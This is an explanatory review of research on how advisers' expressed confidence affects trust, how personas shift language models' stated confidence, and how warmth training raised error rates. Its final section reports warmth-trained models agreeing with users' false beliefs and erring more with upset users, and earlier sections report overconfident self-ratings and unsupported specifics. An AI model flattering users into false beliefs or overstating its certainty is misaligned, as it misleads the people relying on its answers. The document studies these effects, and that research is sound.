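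In all but one of the studies, people who saw the range followed the advice more, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This held whether or not they had information about the adviser's past performance. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people whose own guess falls outside the range may realize they are probably wrong. A range also contains more information than a single number, so the result doesn't mean that people like uncertainty itself.

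For assistants, the exact wording could matter a great deal. A forecaster can describe a future game as uncertain, but an assistant that is unsure about a settled fact, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, can only express doubt about its own knowledge. Participants marked advisers down for saying "I am not sure". OpenAI tells its models to prefer phrases such as "I think", which are closer to that wording than to the ones participants liked. "I'm 70% confident that it's Canberra" might do better, since the same form did about as well as a flat prediction in sport, but the experiments didn't cover settled facts.

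Research on company leaders also suggests that the source of the doubt matters, though the results are mixed. *When leaders disclose uncertainty* compares leaders who describe themselves as uncertain with leaders who describe the situation as uncertain. Leaders who attributed the uncertainty to the situation fared better in the first two studies, but the third found no significant difference. Its 217 participants considered a chief executive who had to choose between two options without knowing which was better. Of these participants, 67% wanted the executive to be open about uncertainty in the situation, and 58% wanted openness about personal uncertainty. These are stated preferences, and people might react differently to a boss who actually sounded unsure.

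People also differ in how they respond to confidence. Price and Stone found that students who scored higher on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. But in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seemed very certain. Advisers who made several predictions could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence if they varied it more from one prediction to the next. If users judge assistants in the same way, an assistant that states 90% confidence in some answers and 40% in others could seem more expert than one that states 90% for everything.

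## What happens to confident advisers once their errors are known

A confident adviser starts with an advantage over a hesitant one, but on the feedback view, a mistake should hurt the confident adviser more. Psychologists have tested this by showing people a confident source and a hesitant one, revealing that both had made mistakes, and asking again which they preferred. Confident sources usually lost their lead if they had put their certainty into words, but often kept it if they had only looked or sounded confident.

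### Witnesses who get something wrong

In the first experiment of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a theft on a campus, according to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007). The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and either made no error or said the thief had left an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it had one. A guilty verdict was as likely when a prosecution witness was unsure and made the mistake as when the witness was sure and made none.

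In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants found the confident witness more credible at first, but favored the unsure one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Both had made a mistake, so accuracy can't explain the switch. The mistakes weren't about the accident, so they mattered only as evidence of how well each witness could judge her own memory.

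Listeners may use confidence as a stand-in for accuracy only until they can judge calibration, but they don't judge calibration just by comparing confidence with results. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, report that a confident witness in experiments by MacCoun and colleagues regained credibility when the mistake turned out to be justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella found the same effect in an experiment of their own, and in another they found that confident speakers who were right lost trust if their evidence had been weak. As examples, they describe a witness who identifies the wrong person because the suspect has an identical twin, and another who identifies the right person without having seen a face. If users reason this way about assistants, a wrong opening time copied from a shop's own website should reduce trust less than one the assistant made up, provided users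 can tell the difference.

Judging calibration also takes attention. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six, and only the adults used calibration to decide whom to believe. In the experiment, as *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes it, two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Both then made further statements with confidence. Adults believed the witness who had been unsure about her mistake. When adults had to do a second task at the same time, they believed the always-confident witness, as the children did. People often consult an assistant in the middle of other work, so they may behave more like the distracted adults.

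### Overconfident people who kept their status

In three studies summarised by Tenney and colleagues, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) got a different result. They measured overconfidence that arose in groups, or produced it experimentally, and looked at how much status others gave overconfident people. Confident people had higher status at first. Even after the others received clear, objective information about everyone's performance, overconfident people had no less status than those who had judged themselves accurately.

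Status in a group differs from credibility on a witness stand, and people may respect a colleague whose facts they would check. But the studies also differed in how people expressed confidence. The witnesses stated theirs, while people in groups rarely do that and mostly show it through their manner. When Kennedy and her colleagues produced confidence experimentally, they also used tone of voice and posture. Moore and Anderson then joined Tenney and two others to test whether this difference in expression explained the conflicting results.

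### Words compared with voice and posture

In the first experiment by Tenney and colleagues, 444 people recruited online practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Each then chose one of two men as a partner for a round in which their chance of winning a prize draw depended on the pair's average score.

Half the participants read what each man had said about his own practice round. The confident one said "I'm confident that I did excellent" and claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people. The cautious one said that he had probably scored below average. The other participants watched 30-second videos in which the men talked about things like where they came from, but not the task. The confident man spread his arms over the chairs beside him, put his hands behind his head and spoke firmly. The cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly and timidly.

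After choosing a partner, participants learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again. The researchers repeated the experiment with a harder task, in which people guessed ages, and with women as the candidates. They also ran it in a laboratory, where students in the voice-and-posture group questioned each candidate in person for a minute and then learned that both had scored about average. The percentages show how many people chose the confident candidate before and after learning the scores:

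| Version | Confidence in words | Confidence in voice and posture |
|---|---|---|
| Male candidates (444 participants) | 68%, then 40% | 69%, then 67% |
| Harder task (201) | 59%, then 36% | 69%, then 66% |
| Female candidates (311) | 69%, then 38% | 71%, then 66% |
| In the laboratory (256) | 60%, then 37% | 66%, then 65% |

In these two experiments, candidates who stated their overconfidence seemed to be penalized more than those who only acted confident, largely because participants favored rivals who had stated their doubt. Participants rated each candidate as a partner from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, the confident man's final rating was almost the same whether he had used words (2.80) or posture (2.82), but his rival's rating differed. The man who had said he probably did badly finished where he started, at 3.19, while the man who had only looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. The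 women's ratings followed the same pattern.

The laboratory version gives better evidence of a penalty. There, the confident candidate's rating fell from 4.39 to 3.50 when he had stated his confidence, but only from 4.74 to 4.33 when he had shown it in person.

Both effects could matter for assistants. If an assistant asked for Australia's capital says "I think it's Sydney," it might keep some credibility when the user learns the answer is Canberra. Saying "It's Sydney" in a flat, subdued tone might not give it that protection, even though it sounds less confident than a lively answer.

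### Plausible deniability and how the experiments tested it

Tenney and colleagues explain these results by plausible deniability. A low score can disprove a claim to have beaten the vast majority of people, but not a confident posture. They add two reasons, drawn from earlier research on communication, why body language is easy to disown. People can't see their own posture, so they can credibly say they didn't mean anything by it. Observers can also repeat someone's words exactly but struggle to describe that person's manner to someone else.

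Their third experiment tested whether such denials are more believable. It repeated the first with 462 people, but when the poor scores came out, both men said "That's what I expected" and claimed they had never been confident. Participants rated how credible each reaction was and how much they trusted each man, again from 1 to 6. The man who had only acted confident averaged 3.63, compared with 2.33 for the man who had stated his confidence.

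This shows that people find it easier to believe a denial when there is no statement to contradict it, but it doesn't show that deniability is why they stay loyal. Confident body language could be so attractive that people overlook the adviser's mistakes.

To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the body language the same and changed what participants thought it was about. In the fourth experiment, participants watched two men silently do tasks on a tablet. The confident man nodded and tapped fluently, while the cautious one moved his head from side to side and hesitated. The researchers told some participants that the men were doing the emotion-guessing practice round, and others that the men were rating products online. All participants then learned that both men had done badly at guessing emotions.

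The share of participants choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47% among those who thought they had watched the men guess emotions, but only from 77% to 63% among those who thought they had watched product ratings. The cover story should have made no difference if confident body language were irresistible, so this result supports plausible deniability. However, 47% is close enough to an even split that participants may have stopped preferring the confident man without coming to prefer the other man.

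People who watched the product ratings may never have thought the man was confident about guessing emotions, in which case he would have had no overconfidence to deny. The fifth experiment addressed this by asking participants directly. The participants, 302 students, played managers and watched five-second clips of two employees announcing business decisions, such as adding a product line. One employee was confident about both of his decisions and the other about only one. Each employee turned out to be right once and wrong once.

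Some students heard the clips, some heard them and also read a statement of how confident each employee was, and some watched with the sound off. Even without sound, students thought the confident man was surer of his decisions, rating him 4.91 out of 6 and the cautious one 3.31. They evidently inferred his confidence about the task from his general manner.

| What students had | Thought the confident man was better at the job, before and after | Believed the confident man about a further decision |
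|---|---|---|
| Video, sound and written statement | 71%, then 42% | 32% |
| Video and sound | 83%, then 45% | 38% |
| Silent video | 73%, then 56% | 57% |

Speaking firmly did not protect the confident man when students could hear which decision he was talking about. Adding the written statement made little further difference. Deniability also protected him less than in the earlier experiments. With the sound off, his final competence ratings were almost identical to the cautious man's, and neither the 56% nor the 57% result differed significantly from an even split.

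### When finding out costs something

Tenney and colleagues gave everyone the scores. Sah and colleagues studied what people do when they have to pay for such information or can't get it.

Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After a first estimate, they received written advice that put the weight within a ten-pound range, along with the adviser's level of confidence. They could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved towards the advice:

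Persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, receives advice of 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway to the advice and scores 0.5. This score measured reliance, while separate questions about qualities such as the adviser's competence and reliability measured credibility.

In the first study, 184 people each had one fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time. Among the advisers who were always wrong, the confident ones received lower credibility ratings than the unsure ones (2.23 against 2.84), which agrees with the witness experiments.

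People then received advice on five more photographs, without confidence levels or feedback. They moved their answers 84% of the way towards the advice of advisers who had been right and 54% of the way towards that of advisers who had been wrong. The advisers' earlier confidence made no significant difference to how much people used their advice, even though people thought worse of those who had been confidently wrong. People may have kept using advice from bad advisers because they knew that the advisers had seen full-length photographs.

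The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied access to feedback. Some participants learned for free how accurate the advice was, some never learned, and some could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. People moved this far towards the advice:

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (not a significant difference) |
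| None | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

Without feedback, an adviser's accuracy had no effect on how much people relied on it, because they couldn't see it. People were more cautious in rating advisers than in following them. They gave confident advisers of unknown accuracy an average credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 for confident advisers they knew to be accurate, but they followed both about equally.

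When feedback cost a ticket, 44% of participants bought it at least once, including 53% of those with an unsure adviser and 35% of those with a confident one. This qualifies the feedback view, because confidence can discourage people from collecting the evidence that would expose it. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards unsure ones. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. But people chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

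The feedback was also expensive for what it offered. It arrived only after the final estimate for each photograph, so it could help only with later ones, and on the last photograph it was useless. Declining it was often sensible. Checking an assistant's answer before acting on it is more useful and may take only a minute, so users might check answers more often than these participants bought feedback.

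Sah and colleagues also try to explain why Price and Stone's students preferred an overconfident financial adviser despite having feedback. Those students apparently had no money at stake and didn't have to make predictions of their own, so they may have paid less attention to accuracy. The overconfident adviser was also only 15 percentage points more extreme than the moderate one, a difference that may have been too small to notice.

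Overconfidence could be a serious problem for users of assistants when the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is too small to notice easily. An adviser who claims 95% confidence and is wrong five times in a row is easy to catch. An assistant that states 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time makes about three mistakes in ten answers, while a calibrated one would make about one. Even the calibrated assistant would make three or more mistakes in about 7% of sets of ten answers. A user who checks only a few answers could see several errors and be unable to tell overconfidence from bad luck.

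### Whether lively text works like voice and posture

Much of this evidence concerns text. Participants read the candidates' claims about their scores, and the advisers who estimated weight stated their confidence as a written percentage. An assistant that writes "It's definitely Sydney" makes the same sort of claim, though people may judge a program differently from a person. The experiments bear on exclamation marks, energy and humour only by analogy with voice and posture.

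A wrong answer can't disprove a phrase like "Ooh, great question!", just as it can't disprove a loud voice. But the other reasons for plausible deniability don't apply to an AI assistant. Users can reread its exact words and send them to a friend, and a company that wrote "playful" into the system prompt can hardly claim that the playfulness was involuntary.

Where the liveliness appears may matter more. The exclamation mark in "It's Sydney!" is attached to a specific claim, like the firm voice that students heard announcing a decision. If the analogy holds, users should rate the assistant lower when they learn that the answer is Canberra. A cheerful greeting or a joke about kangaroos is more like the confident nodding during the product ratings, because it isn't about the answer. That kind of liveliness could keep making the assistant seem capable after several mistakes.

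All this assumes that lively text makes an assistant seem confident. The actors used open posture, eye contact, fluent speech and a strong voice, which people readily take as signs of confidence. They didn't tell jokes or gush. Readers could take a joke as a sign of friendliness and conclude nothing about competence. Lively text would then give the assistant no advantage in perceived competence for deniability to protect.

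Familiarity could also weaken the effect. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people may read the manner of friends and coworkers more accurately than that of strangers, because they know how it varies between situations. If a persona is equally cheerful about every question, users have no variation to learn from, but regular users may come to ignore the cheerfulness.

A direct test could give people two assistants that make the same mistakes with the same stated certainty. One would write plainly, and the other would be lively in either its greeting or the answer itself. Participants would choose between the assistants before and after seeing the correct answers. If plausible deniability extends to text, the lively assistant should lose more of its lead when the answer is lively than when the greeting is.

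## Whether a persona changes how certain a model says it is

An experiment can give a plain assistant and a lively one the same stated certainty, but real personas may change it. If the reward view is right, a model will claim more certainty when it plays an enthusiast, even if it is equally accurate. Researchers have found that some personas change stated confidence in some models, occasionally with accuracy about the same. No study appears to isolate the effect of enthusiasm.

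### Experts, laymen and demographic personas

Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from the first half of 2024, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The hardest questions came from GPQA, a set whose writers had or were pursuing PhDs.

Models that answer a question and rate their confidence in the same reply usually claim between 80% and 100%. Xu and colleagues therefore separated the two steps. In one prompt, the model answered ten questions. In another, it saw the questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. A model that estimates eight and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that set. This method, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, roughly halved the average calibration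 error across the nine combinations of subject and difficulty:

| Model | Error when confidence came with the answer | Error when confidence came separately |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 points | 13.2 points |

The paper reports a 58.4% reduction in error for GPT-4o, but in its detailed results that figure is Claude's, and GPT-4o's error fell by about 43%. The improvement came mostly from hard questions. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points, apparently because it now underestimated its accuracy.

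Xu and colleagues then used the method to compare the personas of an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person. All three models overestimated the expert and underestimated the layman, relative to their estimates for themselves. Their accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

The prompts make this weaker evidence than it seems. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To measure confidence, they described someone called A, who was an expert or a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer. The model predicted that a physicist would do better than a layman on physics questions, but it never rated its own answers while playing the physicist. Its prediction is true of people but failed for the model, because telling a model to be a physicist doesn't teach it any physics.

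The demographic personas provide a better test. The prompt gave the model a race, gender and age group, and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Accuracy again barely changed. Llama and Claude underestimated themselves in every demographic persona, and did so more as women than as men or non-binary people. They were also less confident as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between. The results for race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among the underconfident ones.

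So a persona can change how confident a model says it is while its accuracy stays about the same, even if the prompt doesn't mention confidence. But these personas made the two models underconfident rather than overconfident, and GPT-4o showed almost no differences between them. All three models are more than two years old, and there appears to be no replication on current ones.

### Personality traits

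Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, came closer to testing a lively persona. They created ten personas, one high and one low in each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and self-doubt). For each persona, they had a language model generate keywords and then turn them into instructions for imitating such a person. They compared these prompts with one that had no persona.

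Playing each persona in turn, the model read a search query and a passage, and rated the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. A rating counted as correct if it matched a human assessor's. The model then stated, still in character, how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers ran five models, three of them with and without step-by-step instructions, on three datasets. This gave 24 comparisons between each persona and the prompt without one.

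They scored confidence with three formulas, in which higher is better:

- R_O = 1 − average confidence in wrong answers
- R_U = average confidence in right answers
- HMR = 2 × R_O × R_U / (R_O + R_U)

R_O rewards a model for avoiding overconfidence, R_U rewards it for avoiding underconfidence, and HMR combines them.

Low conscientiousness did better than the prompt without a persona on both R_O and HMR in all 24 comparisons. Its instructions describe someone relaxed and spontaneous who often leaves tasks until the last minute. High neuroticism also reduced overconfidence in every model except DeepSeek-v3. However, both personas tended to lower the models' stated confidence in correct answers. High conscientiousness raised several models' confidence in correct answers but did little to lower their confidence in wrong ones.

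HMR can't establish that low conscientiousness improves calibration, although Chen and colleagues describe it as doing so. An assistant that gets 70 of 100 answers right scores 0.18 if it always states 90% confidence, 0.42 if it always states 70%, which is perfectly calibrated, and 0.50 if it always states 50%, which is underconfident by 20 points. For any assistant that always states the same confidence, HMR is highest at 50%, regardless of accuracy. A persona can therefore improve a model's score by lowering its usual high confidence, without making it better calibrated.

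The high-extraversion persona was the closest to an enthusiast. Its instructions called for "vivid, expressive language", positive emotion and anecdotes. Psychologists have linked extraversion to overconfidence in people, but Chen and colleagues saw no clear sign of this except in Llama-3-70B. This counts against the reward view, especially as the prompt told the model to speak "with enthusiasm and confidence". However, the model replied only with numbers, so the persona could not affect its wording. A persona might write "It's definitely Canberra!" where a plain assistant writes "I think it's Canberra", yet both might give 90% when asked for a figure.

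The clear effect of agreeableness was on accuracy. In every model and dataset, the low-agreeableness persona, a blunt sceptic, matched the human ratings better than the prompt without a persona, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement. With DeepSeek-v3 on one dataset, this measure rose from 0.275 to 0.308, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The warm, highly agreeable persona rarely did better than no persona. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models rate too generously, and that a disagreeable persona offsets this. Because accuracy differed between personas, the study can't show how each would affect confidence at equal accuracy.

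An assistant's default persona may also be less neutral than these comparisons imply. In Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. If the default persona is already conscientious, and conscientious personas are overconfident when they are wrong, a more playful persona could lower a model's stated confidence.

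### Expert personas in longer answers

Research on newer models has looked more at the quality of answers than at confidence. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist. They gave each task to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the role.

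The role raised scores for expert depth by as much as 20 percentage points in seven of the eight models, but Claude's score hardly changed. Scores for following explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight. Six models also scored slightly lower, by at most 2.5 points, on avoiding unsupported specifics, meaning citations, statistics or names with no basis in the conversation. The graders didn't check whether these specifics were false.

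Unsupported specifics can make an answer sound surer without any epistemic marker. "This drug cuts deaths by 23%" contains no "definitely", but it suggests that the writer has seen the trial. A count of hedges would miss this. However, Ji and colleagues didn't measure how certain the answers sounded. The role also changed accuracy, raising correctness scores in seven models and lowering Claude's by 4.6 points.

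Earlier research on expert personas found that their effects on accuracy were often small and hard to predict. One 2026 study, PRISM, found that expert personas made models worse at tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

### Separating the persona from the rest of the prompt

Many persona prompts also tell the model how sure to sound. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* instructed its neurotic persona to mention "fears or doubts" and its emotionally stable one to "convey confidence". *MetaFaith* (2025), a project on getting models to express their uncertainty, includes a prompt that describes a "shy and bashful" assistant and tells the model to use hedging language. If the shy assistant hedges more, the cause could be either its character or the instruction to hedge.

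Even irrelevant text can change stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks before questions to three small open models. Some remarks praised the model ("You are a genius"), some insulted it, and some were unrelated to the task, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy."

| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence, out of 10 | Correlation with internal confidence |
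|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Irrelevant remarks raised confidence about 60% as much as praise did. If a prompt to act as an enthusiast raised a model's confidence by the same amount as the irrelevant remarks did, the enthusiasm might have had little to do with it. Researchers would need to compare the enthusiast prompt with a neutral one of similar length, rather than with no prompt.

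Short persona prompts could also exaggerate the effect a persona has in a finished product, where the character may have a long description. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) added single traits to detailed profiles of people. In models without assistant training, a trait added this way had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. A model told only "You are enthusiastic" might therefore react much more strongly than one given a page-long character description that mentions enthusiasm.

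### How a persona could affect certainty

One possible mechanism is that the model imitates the people whose writing it learned from. If enthusiastic reviewers often call things "the best ever", a model playing one may copy their sweeping claims as well as their exclamation marks. The demographic results from Xu and colleagues are the best evidence for this. Their prompts never suggested that women were less sure of themselves, so the stereotype must have come from Llama and Claude.

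If imitation is the explanation, the effect of enthusiasm should depend on the character. An excited salesman would make confident claims, but an excited beginner might say "I'm so new to this, but I think it's Canberra!" Tests with only one enthusiastic character could easily give misleading results.

If a model copies an enthusiast's stock phrases before it gives a percentage, those phrases might also influence the confidence it reports. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified short phrases associated with confidence in models' written reasoning. Prompting the models to avoid those phrases changed the models' confidence.

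Stated confidence can change without accuracy changing because the two depend partly on different processes inside a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* traces much of the overconfidence in stated ratings to a small group of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Altering the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. A persona that acted on these components could raise a model's stated confidence without changing its answers, but the study didn't test personas.

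Another possibility is that models represent enthusiasm and certainty in overlapping ways, so that increasing one increases the other. Researchers could look for such links with persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe how it works:

1. The model answers questions under instructions to show a trait, such as hyperbole, and again under instructions to avoid it.
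2. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and average them over each set of answers.
3. They subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is the persona vector for hyperbole.
4. While the model writes new answers, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations h, so that h becomes h + αv. A larger α pushes the model harder towards the trait, without any mention of it in the prompt.

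Zeng and colleagues made vectors for 53 traits in two open models. Hyperbole was among the traits that increased most in both models, along with other exaggerated or undesirable styles. In one model, they also increased 19 traits two at a time, such as assertive with charismatic. Of the 171 pairs, 64 worked well together. In 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both were weakened.

These pairs show whether a model can display two traits when researchers push both, but not whether pushing one also produces the other. To test that, researchers could push only "passionate" and measure whether answers become more assertive or show less epistemic humility. All three traits are already on the list of 53.

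Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used vectors for passionate and humorous personas and for hallucination, or making things up. In each of two small models, they found three attention heads (components that carry information between words) that contributed strongly to every persona tested. Liveliness and hallucination therefore seem to rely on some of the same components. But a head can produce different vectors for different traits, so the overlap doesn't show that making a model livelier also makes it hallucinate more.

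The same experiments suggest that researchers could change a model's liveliness without greatly changing its accuracy. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. MMLU may be too insensitive to detect a change in accuracy, though, because scores fell little even when the steering made the model's writing incoherent. Izawa and colleagues didn't measure how certain the model said it was.

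### The missing experiment on enthusiasm

To isolate the effect of enthusiasm, researchers could ask one model the same factual questions under plain, enthusiastic, witty and expert personas. The prompts would describe each character without mentioning confidence or doubt. Another prompt would add irrelevant text to the plain one to match the length of the others. Each persona would need several wordings and at least one detailed profile, in case a single phrase caused the result.

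Accuracy could differ between personas, as it did after training for warmth, so the researchers would have to match it. They could compare only questions that every persona answered the same way, which would make accuracy identical. But a model's answers tend to be most consistent on questions where it has little uncertainty, so this sample would include few cases where a persona could understate it. In a second version, the researchers could supply an answer, right or wrong, and ask each persona to write a reply that gives it. This would include many errors, but a model might hedge because it detected that the supplied answer was wrong.

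The researchers would then measure certainty in three ways.

Researchers could compare personas by counting the hedges and assertive words, such as "definitely", that each one uses without being asked about confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from five open models told to be accurate and concise. Of their wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, but only 2.1% used assertive wording. An enthusiastic persona would therefore have few hedges to remove but could add much more assertive wording.

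Their coding scheme would need one change, because it puts a bare "Canberra" in the same category as "likely Canberra". Coders would also need practice. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed only moderately on certainty until they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

About 14% of all answers to the clearly worded questions contained a hedge. If an enthusiastic persona halved that share, a simple comparison would need roughly 300 answers per persona for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

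Software could extend the count to thousands of answers. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) used a program that rates the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6. Before relying on this program, researchers should check that it gives "I think it's Canberra" the same score whether or not "Ooh, great question" comes first.

In a separate copy of the conversation, researchers would ask the model, still in character, for the percentage chance that its answer was right. They would have to use the same request for every persona, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models' stated confidence varied with how researchers asked for it. Also asking the original question ten times would show whether a persona had changed the model's internal confidence or only the confidence it reported.

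**Readers' impressions.** People who hadn't seen the prompts would estimate how sure the writer of each reply was. A second group would do the same for versions without the jokes and exclamations but with every expression of certainty or doubt kept. If the second group thought the writer was less sure than the first group did, the lively tone must have conveyed certainty beyond what was stated.

The three measures could disagree, and each pattern would have a different meaning:

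| Enthusiast compared with the plain persona | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fewer hedges and higher percentages | The persona makes the model claim more certainty, as the reward view predicts. |
| Fewer hedges but the same percentages | Its ordinary answers sound surer, but asking for a number corrects the impression. |
| Same hedges and percentages, but readers think it is surer | The tone misleads readers although the model claims nothing extra. |
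| No difference on any measure | Tone and certainty are separate in this model, as the separability view predicts. |

The experiment would need to cover several current models, because a result from one might not apply to another. Demographic personas changed how confident Llama and Claude were but hardly affected GPT-4o.

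## Whether training for warmth makes models less accurate

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that models trained to be warmer lost accuracy because of the warmth, whereas Shi and colleagues mostly blame the training itself. Together, their results suggest that warmth can cause errors, particularly when users are upset or mistaken, but that some of the loss comes from how researchers train the models.

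### Five models trained to sound like a close friend

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that training a model for warmth would change more than its tone. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. If models learn from text that combines warmth with these habits, training for warmth could also strengthen the habits.

The training data came from 1,617 conversations sampled from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The sample was balanced across six types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of the assistant's responses as if the user's closest friend had written them. It was instructed to preserve every factual detail, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings.

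The researchers fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a metric that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". The metric is crude. In examples from Shi and colleagues, "Just OK." scores higher than a sympathetic reply that offers to listen. However, human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

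Each model then answered questions from four tests in its own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers:

| Test | Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative or friend | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 500 questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods | 5.4 points |
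| TriviaQA | 500 trivia questions | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after controlling for differences between tests and models. This was a large change, because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. The average relative increase was 60%.

### Why the headline figure is 10 to 30 points

The study's abstract reports that warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors. The University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, repeats the range, and a news item by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes warm models as "up to 30% less accurate". These figures are all well above the average of 7.43.

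The higher figures come from particular models and situations. The researchers also asked each question with an added remark, for example that the user was sad, felt close to the assistant or had a career at stake. They asked every version with and without a false belief, such as "I told them I think the answer is London." An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the results for each model. These are the extra errors that the warm versions made, in percentage points:

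| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

In the full results, the gap reached 10 points in just over a third of the 90 combinations of model and situation, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. For an ordinary question, 7.43 points is a better estimate than 10 to 30.

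The phrase "up to 30% less accurate" also presents a drop in percentage points as a percentage drop. When a sad user stated a false belief, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 77% to 49%. That is a drop of about 28 percentage points, or 36% of its original accuracy.

When users expressed sadness, the average accuracy gap from warmth training widened to 11.9 points. Admiration for the assistant narrowed it to 5.24 points, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Sadness had a large effect in both Llama models and Qwen-32B, but in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, warmth training reduced accuracy less when the user was sad than when the question was plain.

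When users stated a false belief, warm models had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models, and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The original models already got about a quarter of these questions wrong, so an 11-point rise means roughly 40% more errors. This is probably where the widely quoted 40% figure comes from.

Sycophancy explains only part of that gap. Across all the situations, warm models had an error rate about 7.6 points higher even when users stated no belief. When users did state one, the gap widened by about 3.4 points, because warmth had made the models more willing to agree with them.

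### What the controls show

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the trait it is meant to teach, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the warm models had simply become less capable. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

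These results make a general loss of knowledge unlikely in the four larger models, but they don't show why the errors appeared in the main tests. On MMLU, a model picks one of four letters and has little chance to reassure the user, whereas the main tests let it answer as it would in conversation.

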